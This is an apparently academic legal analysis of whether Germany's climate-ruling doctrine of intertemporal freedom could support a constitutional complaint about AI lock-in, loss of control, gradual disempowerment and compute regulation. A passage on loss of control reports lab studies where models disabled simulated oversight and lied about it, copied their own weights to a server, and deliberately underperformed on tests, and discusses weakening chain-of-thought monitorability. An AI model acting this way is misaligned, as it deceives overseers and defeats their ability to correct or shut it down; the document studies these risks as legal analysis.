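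An AI case might meet the second of Geiger's requirements more easily than the speed limit did. Emissions are interchangeable, so the state can always make up for one source by cutting another. But if a single decision gave an AI system a role from which nobody could later remove it, the state could not make up for that decision elsewhere. The first requirement would remain difficult to meet, because it again depends on a constitutional duty to impose restrictions later.

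### The complaints against the amended Climate Act

New complaints give the court an opportunity to say more. Luisa Neubauer and other complainants from the first case have joined Greenpeace, Germanwatch and many others in bringing them, according to a summary by their lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther. One complaint (1 BvR 2113/24) challenges the emission path in the amended Climate Act and the weakened procedure for correcting course. A second (1 BvR 2240/24), lodged on 30 September 2024, challenges the lack of actual measures, mainly in transport.

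Other environmental associations have also brought complaints. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, or DUH (2024), relies on the right to life and on freedom that the Basic Law protects "intertemporally". The solar energy association SFV asks the court to strike down several amended provisions and set a deadline for parliament to replace them. In March 2026 the two complaints involving Greenpeace were still pending, and the lawyers could not say when the court would decide.

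The government's defence concerns the condition that the judges set in 2022. According to Rechtsanwälte Günther's circular *Zukunftsklage* (2025), which has the wrong year on its first page, and a brief of 12 March 2026, the government denies that a national emissions budget follows from the Paris Agreement. It also claims wide discretion for parliament and points to the EU and the international level. Table.Briefings' *Constitutional complaints* (2026) also reports that the government cites the EU's responsibility and the possibility of adjusting its own policy later.

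If the court agreed that Germany has no budget of its own, the federal Act would be in the same position as the state laws. The argument from future freedom would then fail in climate law, where the court developed it, and little would be left to apply to AI.

The complainants have the opposite difficulty, because by their figures Germany has already used up its emissions budget. The Advisory Council on the Environment told the court that Germany has nothing left of its share of the budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. The larger budget, for a 67% chance of staying within 1.75°C, would run out in 2033 if emissions fell in a straight line, twelve years before the 2045 deadline for neutrality. The complainants consider 1.5°C the right measure because the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion of July 2025, treated it as the decisive threshold under the Paris Agreement.

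In 2022 the judges explained the advance effect by saying that emissions now reduce the amount left for later, but if nothing is left, today's emissions can't reduce it further. Rechtsanwälte Günther concede that there is no longer a budget to spread fairly over time. But they argue that the state's duty has only become stricter, since every further tonne deepens the overshoot and requires harsher measures later. They want the court to examine strictly whether each emission the state still permits is necessary to protect other constitutional interests, such as people's present freedom. They do not ask for an immediate end to all emissions, which would itself be disproportionate.

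In the second complaint, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) apply this to parliament's failure to act. They argue that the state must at least follow the path in the Climate Act and not weaken existing measures. They add that the complaint serves to preserve the choices of later parliaments, which will have fewer options if the present one does nothing.

These are one side's arguments in a pending case, but the result will matter for other fields. If the court accepts them, the right to future freedom will no longer depend on a remaining quantity that people can share out. It will be enough that a constitutional duty exists and that delay makes it harsher to fulfil. A ruling that parliament can violate this right by omission would also help an AI complainant. Even so, the climate complainants would be relying on a numerical temperature limit, and AI law has nothing similar.

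### Pensions and public debt

Gregor Kirchhof, a professor of public and tax law in Augsburg, has made the most detailed attempt to extend the argument beyond climate law. In *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung*, Kirchhof (2022) argues that the new protection is rooted in the rights to freedom, not in Article 20a. In his view, because freedom concerns much more than the environment, the protection can apply wherever two narrow conditions are met. A development must be essentially irreversible, and an "intertemporal budget" must connect present and future so that a decision now is certain to lead to interferences with freedom later, even if the exact form of the burden is still unknown.

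Kirchhof finds both conditions in social insurance. Germany finances its state pensions on a pay-as-you-go basis, which means that current contributions pay for current pensions. The birth rate has been around 1.4 since the 1970s, and people live longer. Kirchhof cites a projection that the number of working people per pensioner will fall from 2.2 to 1.1 by 2040 if the retirement age stays the same. Suppose that contributions alone paid for the pensions:

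- at 2.2 workers per pensioner, each worker pays for 1 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.45 of a pension
- at 1.1 workers per pensioner, each worker pays for 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91 of a pension

The burden on each worker doubles unless pensions fall, people work longer or money comes from somewhere else. Kirchhof concludes that lower contributions or higher benefits today mean higher contributions later if benefits are to stay at the same level. In his account, the constitution obliges the state to maintain insurance systems that it forces people to join. He infers that parliament must reform them now, although it has wide discretion over how.

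Geiger rejects this extension of the argument. He thinks nobody can predict contribution rates several decades ahead, because they depend on migration, the labour market and the world economy. He also doubts that the law compels the state to burden the young, since parliament could reduce benefits instead.

His second objection is the stronger one. The arithmetic shows that somebody will have to pay, but the constitution does not specify who. Kirchhof himself notes that the retirement age affects both what people pay in and what they receive. A later parliament can therefore choose how to divide the burden among contributors, pensioners and taxpayers, while the climate ruling rests on the idea that a later parliament will have hardly any choice. Kirchhof's budget connects the present with the future but sets no cap. He also finished his book in October 2021, three months before the court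 required a budget that binds the legislature in question.

The book grew out of an opinion for an association of family businesses, which would benefit from lower social contributions. This origin shows that people can use the right to future freedom for very different political aims, including a smaller welfare state, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Kirchhof and Geiger agree that the new right does not apply directly to public debt. Kirchhof argues that the constitutional limit on borrowing, the "debt brake", gives individuals no rights. This is not convincing, because Article 20a gives them none either, and the complainants of 2021 relied on it through their own rights to freedom. Geiger gives better reasons. He regards the debt brake as a special and exhaustive rule on how to divide the burden of debt over time, and he asks where the limit of the budget would lie, since a state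 can in purely financial terms go on borrowing.

Kirchhof still sees an indirect role for the idea. If parliament borrowed so much today that a later one could no longer take out loans, even in a natural disaster or a pandemic, it would in his view unconstitutionally restrict the later parliament's power over the budget. The loss would be of democratic choice, not individual freedom. This argument requires only a point beyond which the later parliament can no longer act, not a fixed quantity that people use up. Kirchhof admits that nobody can yet name this point for public debt.

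### The South Korean ruling

South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result under a different constitution when it ruled on the country's framework act on carbon neutrality on 29 August 2024. The act set a target for 2030 and a goal of neutrality by 2050, but no quantified targets for 2031 to 2049. The court held that this gap violated the constitution because it could shift an excessive burden onto the future, and it gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to close it. The court upheld the 2030 target, as the German court had done with Germany's.

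The Korean judges, however, relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment, which they held the state had failed to protect sufficiently. This is closer to the German claim that failed in 2021, which was based on the state's duty of protection. The Korean complainants did not have to show that the constitution would force a later parliament to restrict their freedom.

So the objection to leaving later decades unplanned does not depend on the Basic Law or on the advance interference-like effect. A court can also base it on a duty of protection if it reviews that duty more strictly than German judges usually do. But the Korean case, like the German one, concerned greenhouse gases, a legislated end point and a path that the legislature could express in numbers. It shows that the objection can be made under another constitution, which is easier than applying it to another subject.

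### The gap in the literature on AI

Work extending the German argument beyond climate law has concentrated on social insurance and public debt. Kirchhof's book has chapters on both and none on technology, and Geiger does not discuss AI. Their disagreement still shows where an AI complaint would meet resistance. Under Kirchhof's conditions, a complainant would need an irreversible development and a firm connection between present decisions and later restrictions. Geiger's conditions add a budget that binds the legislature, and the complainant would almost certainly lose under them.

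The judges explained why Article 20a limits parliament's discretion by observing that democratic politics works in short electoral periods and that future generations have no voice in it. *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, quotes the passage at length. One might try to use these two points in place of the budget, since both apply to AI as much as to the climate, but the judges did not use them to create similar limits in fields where the constitution contains no such provision.

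A complainant who overcame this obstacle would still face parliament's usual discretion. The research service notes that the court allows more discretion when a subject is complex and still developing, as AI is, and less when important rights are at stake. Parliament can rely on its own forecasts only if it has investigated the facts carefully and used the sources available to it. Where data can settle a question, it may not assume a different answer. A complainant could therefore challenge parliament for never seriously examining whether its AI policy would close off later choices. This would show a fault in how the law was prepared, but not yet a violation of future freedom.

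## Choosing the AI outcome, the state act and the claimant

A constitutional complaint about AI needs a loss of freedom, a German state act that helps to cause it, and a person who will suffer it. The climate complainants could point to drastic emission cuts after 2030, the emission amounts allowed by the Climate Change Act, and their own lives in Germany in the 2030s. An AI complainant has to find equivalents that are linked in the same way. Even a terrible outcome cannot support the complaint if no German state act helps to cause it.

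The obvious candidates for the AI outcome are AI lock-in, loss of human control, and foreclosed democratic choices. Research on them was not written with the German ruling in mind, so every legal conclusion about them is an inference from the court's orders.

### AI lock-in

AI lock-in is a state of affairs that AI creates or maintains and that later people cannot realistically change. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. Many of its examples are milder. Data centres and their supply chains are expensive and long-lived, so they are difficult and costly to change, but a later parliament could pay for the change, as Germany did when it closed its nuclear power stations.

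A permanent arrangement would need something to enforce it after its founders have died or changed their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which recommends an essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman as the best extended discussion of the subject, explains how AI could make this possible:

1. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI systems much more easily.
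2. Governments could use AI to make commitments that they cannot withdraw, even if every party comes to regret them.
3. If a world government formed, no rival state would be left to overturn the arrangement, and its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a less dramatic mechanism, in which people and an AI system keep confirming each other's mistakes. In its mathematical model, the members of a group estimate some true value, partly from what the others report. A matrix W records how much weight each member gives to the others. The result depends on the spectral radius of W, which measures how strongly an opinion grows as it circulates through the group. If the radius is below 1, everyone's estimate settles on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one member's estimate has probability 0 of settling on the truth, and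 under a further mathematical condition this holds for every member.

In a group of 101, such as one AI system and 100 people, the opinions start to reinforce themselves once each side gives the other's reports more than a tenth of full weight. The arithmetic is simple:

- 100 people × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

That is not much trust, so lock-in looks easy in the model. But the paper mentions forces that pull people and AI systems away from lock-in, and leaves open how these forces interact with the feedback loop. Also, a false belief that everyone shares does not yet restrict anyone's freedom.

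The best reason to doubt permanent lock-in is that AI systems help to build their own successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem for a government that wants to guarantee other countries that its AI will never help to violate their sovereignty, even after the system is replaced. One solution would be an AI system that refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. But developers already struggle to steer a single system reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. A dictator who wanted permanently loyal AI would have the same problem. Even if the dictator failed, though, people might not regain their freedom, since the later systems could end up following goals that nobody chose.

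### Loss of human control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires "no clear path to regaining control". The second wording is closer to the climate ruling, which accepted that warming was largely irreversible "as things currently stand". The first also covers outcomes that people could reverse at great cost, which would be harder to fit into the court's argument.

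According to the *International AI Safety Report*, three conditions would have to be met at once. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to other computers. They would need a tendency to use these abilities, either because somebody told them to or because training gave them goals their developers did not intend. And people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm. A system with access to cloud computing has more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does.

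Researchers have produced parts of this behaviour in laboratories. In one study, models that had to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In the same study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Other models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

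These experiments took place in artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or the researchers detected them. The August 2026 *Singapore Consensus* likewise treats such findings as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report* also judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough. That judgement goes out of date quickly, because by the report's figures the length of the tasks that agents can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, task length would have grown about 2.7-fold in the ten months to December 2026.

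Recent evidence weakens the argument, made by some experts, that loss of control is implausible because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Developers often monitor a model through its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent's undesirable behaviour. They reported on 2 December 2026 that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

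OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

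Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor. But a state that cannot tell which systems are dangerous will notice a problem late and may have to restrict safe systems along with dangerous ones. Christoph Winter (2026) also warns in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

### Foreclosed democratic choices

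People could also lose control without any AI system escaping or disobeying, if they come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own influence fades. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control. It can lead to foreclosed democratic choices, which are decisions that later voters or parliaments have the formal power to make but can no longer make in practice.

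Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of how this could happen:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
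4. Where the economy or the state already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue it more effectively than people do.
5. Lost influence in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their profits from AI to shape policy.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and most governments depend on taxing their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI companies.

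They make the same argument about force and law. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population, but automated security forces might never refuse. Politicians might keep voting on laws while asking AI systems which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) points out that AI agents can already write legislation and interpret contracts. He expects them to produce and enforce law as well as use it, which could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. But he thinks they could also strengthen the rule of law, and that people can still shape how this develops.

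A parliament may also lose the expertise it needs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, describes a world around 2049 in which urgent crises keep interrupting long-term work until the people who can do it leave. The institutions survive, but within decades they can no longer plan ahead. In this scenario, the values built into the AI systems of 2026 also stay in force after moral opinion has changed.

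There is some evidence that individuals become dependent on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But these effects are very different from a parliament losing the ability to govern, and the report calls the idea that they could add up across society highly speculative.

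*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. The objection is reasonable, because a society in which most people lose their income may not go on peacefully building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressures in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other, and that a state with advanced AI might suppress protests before they had any effect. Their comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Germany would also start with working institutions, so gradual disempowerment there is far from certain.

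### Who takes the freedom away

On the narrow reading of the climate ruling, a burden shift counts only if the constitution will compel the state to impose the later restrictions, so the complainant has to ask who will take the freedom away.

If an AI system takes the freedom away, the danger comes from outside the state and falls under the state's duty of protection. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the duty to protect life and health from pollution applies "regardless of who or what circumstances are the cause", and there is no obvious reason to treat AI differently. The duty also covers unlawful interference by other people, so it applies if a company takes the freedom away.

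The source may even be impossible to identify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems becoming embedded in society, with no single agent or defining event. A complainant could hardly say which earlier state measure would have prevented it.

Lock-in by a future government is more promising in one respect, because the state itself would restrict people. But the narrow reading would not cover it, because the Basic Law would forbid a regime with loyal AI police from oppressing the population rather than require it to. That reading protects people against later restrictions that are lawful, and leaves them to challenge unlawful ones when they come. This makes sense as long as courts can still stop a government that breaks the law. The danger of permanent AI lock-in is that they might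 not be able to. A broad reading could take this into account, but the court has never adopted one.

The remaining possibility is a lawful state that still has control but sees that it may soon lose it. To protect people's lives, it might have to shut down AI systems that hospitals, banks and employers depend on, ban certain models, or control who may own powerful computers. Such measures would restrict people's property, choice of occupation and general freedom of action.

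The successful claim in the climate case concerned the state's later measures against warming. To match it most closely, a complainant in an AI case should object to the emergency measures the state would later take to prevent a loss of control. The constitution would have to compel these measures through the duty of protection alone, and the court has left open whether it can.

The scenario also requires that the state can still restrict AI. A court cannot punish an AI system, but it can order a company to switch it off, and the police can seize the computers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) therefore overstates its case that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law. It argues that a system that is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment acts neither legally nor illegally. If AI were beyond the reach of law, no later state could restrict it effectively, and an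 argument about the severity of those restrictions would be pointless. Veitch's point is stronger for agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own money, since no single operator can stop them.

Human extinction belongs under the duty of protection because it would leave no one whose freedom a state could restrict. The prospect of extinction can still matter to the argument about freedom, since it could justify very harsh emergency measures.

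Some complainants claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The court replied that other fundamental rights already oblige the state to prevent environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". It found no violation because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and set emission targets that it would continue to update. A court could similarly dismiss a complaint about AI catastrophe by pointing to existing safety rules.

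The judges also imagined an environment so toxic that adaptation could save people's lives, health and property but not a meaningful social, cultural and political life. A separate right to minimum living conditions might then have a purpose of its own. This reasoning fits gradual disempowerment well, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder scenario in which people stay safe and prosperous but lose all real influence over their government. The judges were discussing the environment, however, and left open how far such a right exists, so a lawyer could cite the passage to support a new argument but not to show that the court has accepted one.

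### The state act

The complainant then needs a state act that permits something irreversible. The most obvious place to look is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. The court could review the Climate Change Act because EU law did not fully determine its content. If the AI Act leaves parliament no choice on a matter, a complainant therefore has little to challenge in Germany.

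The Act's content also fits the climate case poorly, because it mostly restricts what companies can do. Postponing its duties looks more like that case, because it spares companies a burden now and leaves the problem for later. But a delay is not harmful in itself, so the complainant would have to identify an irreversible change that happens during it, such as a hospital system becoming unable to work without a particular AI product.

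The German law that implements the Act is easier to challenge, since parliament makes it. It mainly determines which authorities supervise AI and how they punish violations. If parliament gives them too few inspectors, dangerous systems may go unnoticed. But it can provide more the following year, so this state act is not irreversible in the way CO2 emissions are.

The release of model weights comes much closer. Once a developer has published them, anyone can keep a copy, and no authority can recall every copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people can then modify and use the model outside any controlled environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. The report adds that published weights may also help more researchers study powerful models.

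The difficulty is holding the state responsible. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic AI systems could lead to a loss of control, but companies usually make these decisions. When a developer needs no permit to publish a model, the state has merely not restricted the developer's freedom. In 2022, the court left open whether such an omission can have an advance interference-like effect. It would be better to challenge a statute that expressly exempted published models from safety duties.

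The government would also reply that developers abroad will publish similar models whatever Germany does. In the climate case, the court did not allow the state to excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere. But it based this on Article 20a, which it read as requiring the state to seek international solutions. It's unclear whether a duty to protect people against AI would also rule out this excuse.

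When the state itself uses AI, it is clearly acting. Veitch describes governments building AI into surveillance, policing, defence and administration in ways that make it increasingly hard to withdraw. He quotes a Palantir manager who said in 2021 that the data company wanted to become "the US government's central operating system". Governments then become customers of the companies they should supervise, and trade secrets can prevent the public from learning how the systems work.

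Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion. Parliament therefore has to decide where machines may replace officials, and a complainant can challenge that decision. The Act also limits the danger, because officials must still make the decisions that call for judgement unless parliament relaxes the rule.

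Most uses of AI by the state are still reversible. An agency can cancel a contract and go back to its old methods while it employs people who remember them, but this becomes harder once they have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The most promising target for a challenge would therefore be a statute that hands an essential public task to AI without requiring the authorities to keep the staff, records and procedures needed to perform it without AI. If the system later turned out to be dangerous, the state would have to choose between leaving it on and depriving people of the service.

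The speed-limit decision requires complainants in principle to challenge the total, not just one part of it. Such a statute might also be exempt from that rule, because parliament cannot make up for a pension office that no longer functions by keeping AI out of the tax office. The complainant would still have to explain why the constitution would force the state to switch the system off.

### The claimant and the arrival of very capable AI

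As in the climate case, the complainant must be a living person who expects to be in Germany when the later restrictions take effect. The court would presumably reject a complaint from an association seeking to speak for humanity, as it rejected those from associations seeking to speak for nature.

Almost anyone in Germany could be individually affected if the later restrictions were broad enough. In the climate case, nearly everything people did caused emissions, and AI use is becoming similarly common. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report* imply that ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. A programmer, a patient or the owner of a small business might all suffer if the state suddenly had to ban systems they depend on. A complaint about a ban on a specialised system would be weaker, because most people would never notice the ban.

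Complainants must also be presently affected, which depends partly on when very capable AI will arrive. When the court considered the health claim in 2021, it only asked whether it could rule out from the outset that the complainants would suffer serious harm in their own lifetimes. A law can also violate fundamental rights before the danger appears, especially where "a course of events, once embarked upon, can no longer be corrected". A complainant in an AI case therefore needs to give a plausible period for the AI's arrival rather than an exact date.

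The trend in the *International AI Safety Report* gives a rough idea. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete continues to double every seven months, it will increase about a thousandfold in less than six years:

- 10 doublings × 7 months = 70 months
- 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A complainant who is 16 today would then be about 22. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and completing long tasks is only one of the abilities that a loss of control would require. Kolt mentions leading AI companies that openly aim to build systems more capable than people, but also cites researchers who doubt that this is feasible. Even on a slow timeline, most of today's young people would live to see the result. A complainant who is 20 now would be about 43 in the scenario set around 2049.

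If the emergency restrictions may come within a few years, older people can complain too, and the danger looks less remote. But the oldest climate complaint waited from 2018 to 2021 for a decision, and complaints from 2024 were still pending in 2026. If AI develops faster than that, a judgment may come too late to influence it. If the restrictions are expected later, the court has enough time to decide, but parliament also has time to change course, so the government can argue that nothing irreversible has happened yet.

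The requirement that the law affect the complainant directly is harder to meet. The emergency restrictions would come from a future statute, so a person bringing an AI complaint would have to show that a present law has already set them irreversibly in motion, without an equivalent of the carbon budget to rely on. Published model weights or a public service that cannot function without AI might be enough, but only if a later duty to restrict their use is already foreseeable. A general fear of what AI may do in the 2030s would not be enough.

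The table compares the three outcomes with the six steps of the climate ruling. The entries for loss of human control cover a case in which the complainant objects to a later state's emergency measures.

| Step in the 2021 order | AI lock-in | Loss of human control | Foreclosed democratic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A present law permits something that uses up later options | Possible if a statute gives AI systems lasting power to enforce rules | Difficult, because the state mostly fails to forbid something | Possible if a statute hands public tasks to AI |
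| 2. Nobody can undo the effect | Only if the arrangement survives each new generation of AI | Likely for published weights, doubtful for dependence on AI | Doubtful while the state keeps people who can do the work |
| 3. The constitution will compel later restrictions | No, it would forbid an oppressive regime | Perhaps, through the duty of protection, which no court has yet decided | No, parliament loses a choice but gains no duty to restrict people |
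| 4. Delay makes those restrictions harsher | Does not apply without such a duty | Plausible if dependence on AI grows | Does not apply without such a duty |
| 5. The distribution of freedom is disproportionate as seen from today | Possible only on the broad reading | Hard to judge without a legal limit on AI risk | Needs a separate argument from the right to vote |
| 6. The law lacks precautions | No expiry date or way to replace the system | No tested plan for shutting systems down | No duty to keep staff and procedures that work without AI |

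## Testing whether delay makes later AI restrictions harsher

Of the three AI outcomes, loss of human control comes closest to the climate case if the complainant objects to the emergency measures a state would later take. The comparison then depends on whether delay makes those measures harsher. In 2021 the court expected delay to make climate restrictions harsher, because a late start would leave less time to develop alternatives to fossil fuels. The clearest reason to expect something similar for AI is that building a system of a given ability takes less computing power every year.

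### How a rule on computing power has to widen

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. They call this computing power "compute" and count it in floating point operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. Very few companies can afford that, so a state could control the most capable models by supervising only those companies.

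Suppose models trained with 10²⁶ operations prove dangerous, and parliament requires a permit for every training run above that amount. A year later, better algorithms and data let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, without needing a permit. Parliament then has to either lower the threshold, which means more developers need permits, or allow dangerous models to be trained without one.

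Better chips add to the problem, because they make each operation cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this gain at about 1.3-fold a year and the gain from better algorithms at about threefold. At the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Over five years the same rate gives:

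- 3⁵ = 243
- 10²⁶ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. Completing 4 × 10²³ operations in the same time would take about 120 chips, which a university or a medium-sized company could own.

### How fast the needs are falling

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Ho now thinks it is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he estimates that the fall is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate covers all of a model's training, including the later stages that teach it to reason. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a lower range of two- to sixfold.

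The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of both ranges | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 900 for 100 days |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 4 × 10²³ | About 120 for 100 days |
| 6-fold | Top of the *International AI Safety Report*'s range | 1 × 10²² | About 4 for 100 days |
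| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 × 10²¹ | 1 for a month |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's range | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 for 13 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, which suggests that nobody should project a very high rate five years ahead. But if Ho's best guess is right, parliament would eventually have to supervise anyone who owned or rented a single chip.

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Researchers compare the training compute of equally capable models, but companies often keep that figure secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly extrapolating such a comparison would give an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research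 Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, is at the high end of the serious estimates. It reaches 60× by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability.

There is also evidence that small developers gain much less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help larger training runs more: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

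Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from the same research that the gains that did not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If only those gains continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would still need about 6 × 10²⁵ in five years, and parliament would hardly have to move its threshold.

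That is probably too low, because the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs and did not test better data or the later stages of training. Ho points out that models improved a great deal over the previous year although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the best explanation.

Even if efficiency improves quickly, competitors may not learn the methods right away. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability, and that part of the advantage is proprietary. A state might therefore have more time than the table suggests before it has to deal with many developers.

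A complainant should also distinguish the cost of training a model from the price of using one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices have fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But a low price only means that more people can use a model somebody else has trained, so the 900-fold figure is not evidence that a training threshold has to fall that fast.

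The rate could also change if AI takes over AI research. Tadepalli models when progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to become able to do more of the research tasks, and the work it gets out of each chip would have to grow faster than the research effort behind it. He estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86. That is a ratio of 1.07, and anything above 1 would be enough. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, progress accelerated this way in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a probability, and his model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If such an acceleration happened, a state that waited for clear danger might have very little time to develop milder measures.

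In 2021 the court accepted uncertain climate figures as evidence of a danger because of the quality control behind the IPCC's reports. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI, so its range of two- to sixfold would be the safest to cite in court. Even that range would cut the hardware needed from about 29,000 chips to between four and 900.

### What an early rule could preserve

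Delay may not be what causes the harsher restrictions. A tonne of CO2 that Germany avoids emitting today remains available for later, but if parliament requires permits for large training runs today, researchers will still find better algorithms, and the permit threshold will have to fall whether the rule dates from 2026 or 2031. An early rule would reduce this tightening only if it also slowed the research, which would be a severe restriction from the start.

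The exception is if efficiency depends mostly on ever larger training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. An early limit on their size would then also slow the fall in compute needs. The same evidence therefore suggests both that the table is exaggerated and that early action would be more useful.

Early action can also preserve means of restraining AI that have little to do with algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Barnett works at MIRI and assumes that governments may one day want to stop the training of more capable models. The table gives five of the developments and what each would mean for the state later on.

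| Development | Barnett's rating | What a later state might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to many owners | Difficult to reverse | Search for the chips and register them |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Supervise smaller computers and restrict research |
| Somebody releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Control who may run AI models |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Take away services that people rely on |
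| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Negotiate |

Most AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, and only a few factories make the best chips. Authorities could record new chips as companies sell them, which would be much easier than finding them years later. Barnett also suggests chips that report their own location, and renting out computing power over the internet instead of selling chips to small buyers. He describes the present costs of his proposals as relatively small.

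Barnett's most useful proposal for a German complainant is to develop equipment that can tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an approved one. With it, a state could stop dangerous training while hospitals and businesses kept using the AI they already have. He says that without monitoring that other countries trust, states might, as a last resort, have to disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries check that the chips have no power.

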